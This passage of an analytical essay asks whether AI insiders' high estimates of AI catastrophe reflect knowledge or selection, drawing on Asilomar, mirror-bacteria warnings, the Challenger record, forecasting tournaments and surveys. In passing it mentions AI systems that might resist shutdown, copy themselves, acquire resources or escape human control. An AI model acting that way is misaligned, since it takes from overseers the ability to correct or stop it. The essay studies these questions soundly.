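In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter. He wrote that researchers had completed more than 250 studies with no indication of harm to people or the environment, and that this had "strikingly altered our assessment". According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg never published the draft because Congress was already losing interest in regulating the research. The NIH loosened its rules later that year. In 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary.

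Two hundred and fifty studies is a fairly short record. If each counts as one trial, the absence of accidents rules out only a risk above 1.2% per study, by the rule of three. The scientists had also worked under containment and, early on, had avoided the experiments that worried them most. But biologists could also test separate steps towards a disaster, such as whether a weakened strain survived in an animal's gut, without risking the disaster itself.

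Some participants came to think the alarm had been excessive, though not always because of the experiments. Watson signed the 1974 letter but already regretted it by the time of the Asilomar conference, when there was little new evidence. He later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and in 1978 he wrote an essay titled *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. Berg changed his mind about the danger as results came in, but grew proud of the conference with age. David Baltimore, another signatory, still maintains that things would have been much worse without it. Judging the danger is separate from judging the conference, since a precaution can be sensible when nobody knows the risk, even if the risk later turns out to be small.

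The safe record is also better evidence about accidents than about deliberate harm. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from Asilomar. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that his presence would have improved the meeting's understanding of that threat.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

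Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things consistently use one form. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, explain the main fear, that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. It might also have no natural predators to keep its numbers down.

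In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. They did not say how likely this was.

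The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life and gave it up. They had hoped to use mirror bacteria to produce drugs, among other things. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* says that synthetic biologists became less enthusiastic as they discussed the goal with specialists in other fields. More knowledge increased the alarm in this case, whereas Bethe's knowledge of fusion had reduced it. One of the 38, the Yale immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, told the AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that an accidental escape could devastate the whole world.

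Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Some scientists think it is more than ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The scientists who issued the warning do not believe that anyone is still trying.

Institutions have responded quickly to the prospect of mirror organisms, which do not exist. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester later that year. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, with regulation of key technologies to follow. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation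 of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises US policymakers to start early on slow measures such as legislation and treaties.

The meetings and workshop on mirror life do not independently confirm the danger, because the scientists who issued the warning organise the meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold the workshop. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reviewed the debate in June 2026, when some scientists were still pressing for a ban or tight restrictions. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which may make monitoring easier but would not show how dangerous they are.

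### How AI compares

| Fear | State of the technology | Harm imagined | What could settle it | Did the alarmed stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the air | Bomb not yet built | End of life on Earth | Calculation | No |
| Nuclear war | Bomb nearly ready, then in use | Destroyed cities, later extinction | Nothing so far | Very few did |
| Recombinant DNA | One or two years old | New diseases, perhaps epidemics of cancer | Contained experiments, in part | Yes, for about seven months |
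| Mirror bacteria | Not yet possible | Mass death across many species | Tests on mirror molecules, in part | Yes, as far as is known |
| Advanced AI | Weaker systems in wide use | Extinction or disempowerment | No accepted calculation or test | A few individuals did |

All these fears began when the technology was new or did not yet exist, which fits the idea that people can more easily become alarmed about a technology with no operating record. But newness alone cannot explain them, because reactor experts were calm when reactors were new. The alarmed scientists also feared something that could spread without further human help, such as a chain reaction or a population of bacteria, or an arms race that no single government could stop. Reactor experts expected an accident to stay in one region. Many AI insiders resemble the biologists more than the reactor experts, because they fear systems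 that could copy or improve themselves.

Other scientists have also imagined the end of humanity, but AI insiders rate it as unusually likely. Compton's reported figure was three in a million, and the median published AI researcher's 5% for extinction or disempowerment is about 17,000 times as high. The comparison is rough because Compton's figure was for atomic tests and the researchers' had no deadline. Neither the 1974 letter nor, apparently, the mirror bacteria warning included a numerical estimate of the risk. The biologists asked for precautions because they did not know the probability, not because they thought it was high.

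The physicist Max Tegmark has tried to calculate the risk of catastrophe from AI, as Compton claimed to have done for the bomb. Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report that Tegmark and three students want researchers to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. His calculation resembles the wartime work mostly in name, because Bethe could compare energy gained with energy lost using physics that other specialists accepted. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting whether an AI can be controlled, so a sceptic can reject Tegmark's assumptions and get a far lower number.

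AI developers can run contained experiments, as biologists did, and these may settle some narrower questions. But biologists could test the strain of *E. coli* they planned to use, while AI researchers can test only today's models, which are weaker than the ones they fear. Some of the danger also depends on what governments and companies do with AI, and laboratory tests will not settle that, just as they did not settle the danger of nuclear war.

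Whether scientists stopped work is an unreliable measure of how frightened they were, because the decision depended heavily on what they would lose by stopping. The biologists gave up a few months of certain experiments, and the NIH, which paid for most of the research, could withhold money from anyone who broke the later rules. The wartime physicists thought they were racing Germany. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious programme, but hardly anyone followed. Some AI lab staff have resigned over the danger, while others argue that a less careful developer would take their place, much as Szilard argued in 1939.

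Some scientists decided to take a risk on other people's behalf. In 1942 Compton approved the first nuclear reactor, under a football stand in Chicago, without telling the university's president. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he reasoned that the president could only have said no.

### Cases chosen because scientists were alarmed

We chose these four cases because scientists were alarmed, so they show that insider alarm has precedents but not how common it is. To measure that, someone would have to list new technologies without knowing what their makers thought, then check how many raised an alarm. Such a list would include many fields whose scientists were not alarmed and which people rarely write about.

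It would also include fields where the public worried more than the experts did. In 1999, after members of the public asked whether Brookhaven's new collider might destroy the Earth, a group of physicists reviewed the danger. Kent points out that one of their arguments, taken alone, ruled out only a risk above about one in 10,000, and that they called this a comfortable margin of error. They dropped the phrase after he objected. The physicists were calmer than that argument justified, though they had good theoretical reasons to think the true risk was zero, and it may well have been.

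The cases are an equally poor guide to how often alarmed insiders are right. The fear about the atmosphere was mistaken, and the fear about recombinant DNA was probably exaggerated, at least for accidents. Nobody has tested the fear about mirror bacteria. The atomic scientists may have helped prevent nuclear war by warning about it, so its absence since 1945 does not show that they were wrong.

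## Do insiders know something others do not?

AI insiders may give higher estimates than superforecasters because they know more. Lab staff work with models that nobody outside has seen, and AI safety specialists spend years studying how such systems could go wrong. If their alarm comes from this knowledge, other people have reason to share it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Insiders see new AI capabilities earlier than outsiders do.
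2. Insiders forecast AI progress better.
3. Such knowledge bears on the chance of a catastrophe.
4. Outsiders would raise their own estimates if they had it.

If all four are true, the people closest to the newest systems should be the most alarmed, and everyone else should catch up as labs release models and publish results.

### The engineers who knew the space shuttle

The engineers who worked on the space shuttle judged its risk more accurately than their managers did. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every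 day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The space shuttles flew 135 missions before NASA retired them in 2011. Two ended in disaster, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, which is about one in 68. If the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million.

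The engineers were much closer to the truth than the managers, though they did not all agree. Feynman reported that NASA's own engineers put the chance of the main engines alone failing at 1 in 300, while engineers at the company that built the engines put it at 1 in 10,000. The managers again said 1 in 100,000.

An outsider could also have come close to the engineers' figure without knowing anything about the shuttle's parts. Feynman cited a count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate to just below 1 in 100. AI insiders have no such record to check their estimates against.

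Inside knowledge can also reduce alarm. Bethe's understanding of fusion made him less worried about igniting the atmosphere than Compton was. Whether inside knowledge should raise or lower our estimates of the risk from AI depends on what the insiders know.

### What lab staff see first

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who answered and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

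The two groups also had similar views of what AI could already do, according to the summary. This is some evidence against the idea that staff know of astonishing secret systems, because such knowledge should have led them to rate AI's present abilities higher. It doesn't rule the idea out, since people asked what AI can do now may think only of models they can name, and staff may be reluctant to hint at confidential results. But the large disagreement was about the future, and lab employees have to extrapolate about that like anyone else.

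Staff may extrapolate differently because they have had better results from AI. Of the US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task well suited to it takes a quarter of the usual time or less. Among staff, the figure was 59%. This difference in experience is real, but it doesn't depend on secret knowledge, since programmers elsewhere can use the released models too. Some of the difference also reflects the work people do. A nurse who expects AI to take over little of nursing by 2030 and an Anthropic programmer who expects it to take over most programming may agree completely about AI.

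When the researchers entered each group's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about how much time AI saves were the largest source of this gap. If growth in 2030 is nowhere near 17%, then being close to the technology misled the staff, at least about the economy. None of the survey's main findings concerned catastrophe, so they don't show whether the same employees also expected a disaster.

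Lab staff do see new models first, because labs train and test them before release. When a model comes out, anyone can try it, and the lab usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and how it behaved in safety tests. The newest unreleased models stay private, as do many training methods, failed experiments and any incidents that the lab left out of the system card. Outsiders can't tell how much information is withheld.

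Much of this advantage, however, lasts only until a model is released. If staff work with a model for six months before its release, outsiders are about six months behind on what it can do. If this early access were the main cause of alarm, outsiders' estimates should rise some time after insiders' do. But ESPAI's median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome did not rise between 2016 and 2023. Most of the researchers who answered had no access to unreleased models, and in 2016 nobody had anything like today's chatbots to preview, so their alarm must have had another source.

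The much higher figures from a few lab employees could still rest on private knowledge. Hubinger, for example, said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Outsiders could not have confirmed this by using Anthropic's models, because only someone inside the company would know whether it had an unpublished plan. His testimony is useful, but it concerns the lab's preparations rather than a new capability. Now that it is public, outsiders can take it into account too.

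### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on whether insiders forecast AI progress better comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Many of the experts had links to effective altruism.

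Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
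3. The organisers combined the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could make final changes.

Participants had to explain their numbers in writing at every stage. Everyone forecast the main catastrophic risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI progress. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, so that participants who gave different numbers would be forecasting the same event.

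The final medians for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| A natural event, such as an asteroid impact, causes human extinction | 0.004% | About 0.004% |
| Anything kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
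| Anything causes human extinction | 6% | 1% |

AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. But nuclear specialists also put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters' figure, and they had no unreleased models to learn from. Something besides early knowledge of AI seems to make specialists rate the danger they study higher.

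The forecasts are also old. Participants last updated them a month before ChatGPT came out, and some have probably changed their minds since.

### Who was right about AI progress

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the outcomes were AI systems' results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did better on all four than either group expected:

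| AI result | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

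The experts did better, though they too thought each result would probably not happen. To estimate how much this should count in their favour, we can divide the probability they gave each result by the probability the other group gave it. Multiplying these ratios across all four results favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But this treats the results as four separate surprises, when the rapid improvement of language models probably explains most of what happened in all four. If we count only one surprise, the experts have a small but real advantage of between 2 and 4 to 1.

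Experts may also have been right about AI without being better informed, because people tend to expect fast progress in technologies they follow closely. The tournament's questions on green technology suggest this. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the median expert forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was about 0.01 million. In both cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were further from the truth.

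Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to always predict no change and to extend the current trend.

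AI experts therefore seem to have known somewhat more than superforecasters about how fast AI would improve, but they did not know nearly enough to predict what happened.

### Forecasting progress and forecasting catastrophe

If knowing more about AI makes people more alarmed, the most accurate forecasters should have given higher estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions, then compared the groups' median estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

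This test could have missed a real link. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and participants differed so little in accuracy that luck may have determined who was in the top group. The institute calls the result limited evidence. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that the alarmed experts have earned our trust by predicting AI progress, or the claim that superforecasters' good record on short-range questions proves the experts wrong about extinction.

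Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any difference in their short-range forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These results are hard to explain if early knowledge of AI capabilities caused their alarm, because such knowledge should affect short-range forecasts most.

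AI experts and superforecasters roughly agreed that machines would become very capable this century, but they disagreed more about AI's effects. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities. The median expert expected one by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

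### Base rates and the particular features of AI

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, and then adjust it for the details. The tournament results suggest that this method works well when there are similar cases to count. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural events, such as large asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists have good evidence for. Karger concludes from this that experts don't exaggerate every small probability.

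The base rate for AI depends on which technologies we count as similar. Suppose we list 20 world-changing technologies, such as electricity and antibiotics, none of which killed a tenth of humanity within five years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance for the next one at (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%. If we instead list 1,000 important inventions, the same formula gives about 0.1%. We can't tell from the history of technology which list AI belongs on.

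Many AI safety specialists argue that AI differs from electricity because it could pursue goals of its own and outperform the people trying to control it. A closer comparison might be with the other human species, which died out after *Homo sapiens* spread around the world. That comparison would give a much higher estimate of the risk. A superforecaster can reply that people have often described a new danger as unlike anything before it, and have usually been wrong.

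Both sides have to decide how much to trust a chain of reasoning about AI systems that don't exist yet. In the tournament, worried participants argued that AI would keep improving quickly, that developers would struggle to align it with human values, and that people would use it widely even if it was dangerous. Less worried participants expected progress to slow, developers to have more success with alignment, and governments or companies to prevent the use of dangerous systems.

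Lab staff have a clear advantage on only some of the questions that affect the chance of catastrophe. They know more than most people about how fast models are improving, and something about how well alignment methods work. Other questions are about politics and institutions, such as whether governments would restrict a dangerous system or how armies and hospitals would respond to an attack. A superforecaster who has spent years predicting elections and wars may know more about these than someone who trains models.

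General beliefs about how fragile the world is may matter more than inside knowledge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Private knowledge of AI models would explain this only if participants thought AI would make those other dangers much worse. A simpler explanation is that some people expect societies to cope badly with any serious shock.

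Karger warned that the truth may not lie between the two groups' estimates. Researchers have hardly tested anyone's ability to forecast very unlikely events, because the test takes too long. If one person says 1% and another says one in a million, and the event doesn't happen, we have learned almost nothing about who was right. Superforecasters have a good record on ordinary political and economic questions over a year or two, but that record may count for little if AI changes the world faster than it has changed before. In that case, Karger thought, there would be more reason to listen to specialists.

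### Do the worried experts know more?

A survey of 111 AI experts found that those least concerned about catastrophe also reported knowing least about AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% answered. They rated how well they knew ideas from machine learning and from AI safety research. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

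Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

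Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. On this reading, learning about the research makes people more concerned. For example, a researcher who has never come across the argument that an AI system might resist being turned off has no reason to worry about it.

Concern about AI could also lead people to study its risks. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to read about instrumental convergence, just as someone who believes in astrology is more likely to know what a rising sign is. Knowing the term is not evidence that astrology is true. Worried people also wrote much of the safety literature, so a test of its vocabulary partly measures who has spent time with worried people.

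Field found that safety researchers knew less than other respondents about some of the harder technical ideas in ordinary machine learning. This is a useful check, since a sceptic could use the same method to argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

The links are also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in answers. Field sent the survey to safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and they made up most of the very few safety researchers in the sample. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions.

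Of the three main groups, people who worked in industry were the most inclined to say that others overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. We would expect the opposite if building AI made people afraid of it. But the industry group was small, and Field did not report how many of its members worked at frontier labs.

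Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so unfamiliarity with safety research did not make most of them dismissive. In ESPAI, too, researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave substantial estimates of the risk, though lower than those of researchers who had thought about such machines a lot. Either more thought raises people's estimates a little, or people who start out slightly more worried think about the subject more.

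An experiment can separate these two explanations, and Field included a small one. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the news article.

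Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of what years of study might do. A better test would be to offer a long course in AI safety to some sceptical researchers, chosen at random from a larger group, and ask the whole group for their estimates a year later. Until someone does this, we know from Field's survey that concern and knowledge of safety research are correlated, but not which comes first.

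### Would outsiders change their minds?

The public seems to reason about AI and jobs much as lab staff do, but expects AI to be able to do less. Sacher and colleagues found that, among both US workers and Anthropic staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in both groups. Outsiders who shared the staff's expectations of AI might well share their conclusions about employment.

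After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human workers cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who accepted the experts' view of AI progress would thus more than quadruple their estimate, but it would still be only a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption.

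Exchanging knowledge directly had even less effect. Months of argument in the tournament changed few minds, so Karger's team then ran a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, roughly 25 percentage points below the other group. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours looking for events that would change their minds by 2030 and on the project's other work. The most informative event they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

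Lab staff might be the first to learn of one of these events, a finding by independent evaluators that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their minds. If an insider knew privately that a model could already do these things, sharing the evidence should raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, though it would still be far below the other group's.

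The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They also gave a 30% chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would either cause human extinction or kill at least half of humanity and leave people much worse off. The concerned group gave 40%. The groups disagreed mainly about how soon powerful AI would lead to disaster, and seeing next year's model a few months early would do little to settle that.

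## Selection of worried people into AI

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists and nuclear war specialists each gave far higher estimates for the danger they studied than superforecasters did. One possible reason is that people who think a danger is small seldom spend their careers trying to prevent it. The specialists may already have been worried when they entered the field, so their higher estimates may not result from inside knowledge or the influence of colleagues.

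If selection explains the alarm, AI safety specialists should be the most worried group of insiders, since people often choose that job because they are concerned about AI. Published AI researchers entered the field for many reasons and should be calmer. The safety specialists should also have been more worried than their classmates before they began the work.

### Where selection can happen

A group's average estimate can change at four points without anyone changing their mind:

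- Students choose a field. Those who fear AI may go into it to make it safer, or may avoid it.
- Researchers choose a job. A worried one may prefer safety research to other AI work, or one lab to another.
- Employees stay or resign. If the worried ones leave, those who remain are calmer on average.
- Survey organisers, conference hosts and journalists choose whom to ask for an estimate, and those people choose whether to answer.

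Suppose 1,000 students graduate in computer science. A hundred of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 1%, so the mean estimate is 2.9%. One in five of the worried graduates joins an AI safety team, compared with one in 100 of the others. Worried graduates then make up 20 of the 29 team members, or about 69%, and the teams' mean estimate is about 14%.

The effect on the median, which most surveys report, is even larger. The median estimate of the risk is 1% among graduates and 20% among team members.

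Resignations can change the figures again. If half of the worried team members resign because they think the work is too dangerous, the teams' mean estimate falls to 11%. A journalist who interviews only the people who resigned will hear an estimate of 20% from all of them.

### Nuclear engineering may have selected the unworried

Sjöberg argued that experts see much less danger than the public in the risks they manage, and suggested that some may have formed this view before they became experts. He and a co-author asked 380 high school students about nuclear power and various risks, especially those of radioactive waste. Students who specialised in technology or economics were the least concerned about nuclear risks and the most favourable to nuclear power. The researchers suggested that future experts would come from groups that already saw less danger as teenagers.

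The students who did not worry said they trusted the people in charge, and they stressed the industry's advanced knowledge and skill. Those who worried pointed to accidents and waste. Where girls' and boys' risk ratings differed, the girls' were more often higher. An industry that hired mostly men would therefore have ended up with calmer staff even if nobody had chosen or avoided it because of the danger.

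The study did not follow the students into their careers, so it can't show that the calm ones became reactor engineers. The economics students were also calm, and presumably few of them went on to run reactors. But if this kind of selection does happen, it would explain a lot. If the 100 worried graduates in the earlier example were 20 times *less* likely than the others to join an industry, fewer than 1% of its recruits would be worried, and the mean estimate among all its recruits would be about 1.1%. The same graduates could supply one profession with a mean estimate of 14% and another with a mean estimate of 1.1%.

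For AI, the nearest equivalent is the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). About 40% of the students surveyed agreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree than the rest, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

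Technical students were among the least worried about nuclear power, but those with some AI training were more worried about AI. Each student took the survey only once, so the results can't show whether the AI class made students more worried or worried students were more likely to choose it.

### Who joined the 2022 tournament

The tournament's organisers recruited many of their experts from among people who already worked on such risks. They contacted university departments, AI companies and organisations concerned with existential risk, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. A notice on the main online forum for effective altruism offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours' work a week over three to four months. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that about 500 people applied. The organisers chose 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists.

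Many effective altruists choose their careers by how much good they can do, and think human extinction would be so bad that making it slightly less likely is worth a career. Someone who finds the arguments about AI convincing therefore has a reason to work on the problem, and the movement often provides contacts and grants. The graduates in the example went through this kind of sorting.

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

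This effect would have been largest if every expert who had been to a meetup had given a higher estimate than every expert who had not. The median expert would still have been someone who had never attended, because 58% had not. But about six in seven of those non-attenders would have given estimates below the published median. The real effect must have been smaller, since some people go to a meetup and remain unconvinced.

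Karger called the experts a "convenience sample", recruited somewhat ad hoc, and said they may have been younger than most people's idea of an expert. He also described selection that worked the other way. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than those who refused. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they would rather work on preventing a disaster than spend 50 hours forecasting one. Karger thought their absence was a fairly small problem, since the tournament's experts gave estimates close to those in other expert surveys. That is only partly reassuring, because people volunteer for those surveys too.

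Many participants also dropped out, including 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. The commenter suspected that the experts who joined at all were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because joining a long forecasting contest is more unusual for a busy scientist than for a superforecaster. Karger doubted that the dropouts had much effect on the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their minds and he thought those who left wouldn't have either.

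Superforecasters may also have sorted themselves by how much they worry about AI. A generalist forecaster who comes to believe that AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to stop forecasting elections and work on AI instead. Forecasters without that fear are more likely to remain generalists. These career changes could explain some of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates, even if everyone in both groups reasoned equally well.

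For a later project, the organisers deliberately chose 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. They took the sceptics from participants who had given very low estimates in the tournament. For the other side, they asked for recommendations of people who could argue the case for concern. They asked staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded the project and has close links to effective altruism, and others in the movement. Because people were selected for their views, the gap between the two sides was useful for studying why people disagree, but not for estimating how common either view is.

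### A summit and a book talk

Estimates are higher still among people who have come together because of the risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and at least a quarter of them said 50% or more.

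The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, which was the median among published AI researchers in ESPAI. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, while ESPAI's was only about AI and had no deadline. Even so, a group in which nobody answers below 5% is clearly not representative of people who know about AI.

Such a group could form without extreme selection. In ESPAI, 47% of those who answered the main extinction question gave at least 10%, and at the summit at least three quarters did. If both groups had come from the same pool, researchers who gave at least 10% would have needed to be only about 3.4 times as likely to attend as the rest to make up three quarters of the summit, and about 21 times as likely to make up 95%.

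When the organisers published the results, one critic objected that they had invited people partly for their beliefs, given them essays by central figures to read before polling them, and then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. One organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk attracts people who take it seriously, but thought the essays had influenced the answers less than the critic supposed. Another reader pointed out that researchers who expect powerful AI to be far off, or who work on present harms such as discrimination, rarely go to such summits.

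The Harvard audience whose estimates averaged 50.5% before the event was self-selected. People came in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, about 180 people attended, and 89 answered the questions both before and after.

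Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. By comparison, 70% of US voters agreed with it in a 2023 YouGov poll, as did 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Advances in AI may have persuaded more people by 2026, but the book's title probably had a large influence on who attended.

The talk raised the audience's mean estimate by about six points, to 56.9%, which is less than the 34-point gap that already separated the audience from ESPAI's researchers. Some of that gap must come from differences in date and wording. But people who knew little about the subject arrived about as worried as self-described experts, as we would expect if people came because they were already worried and their worry didn't come from knowledge of the subject.

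### Companies that worried people founded

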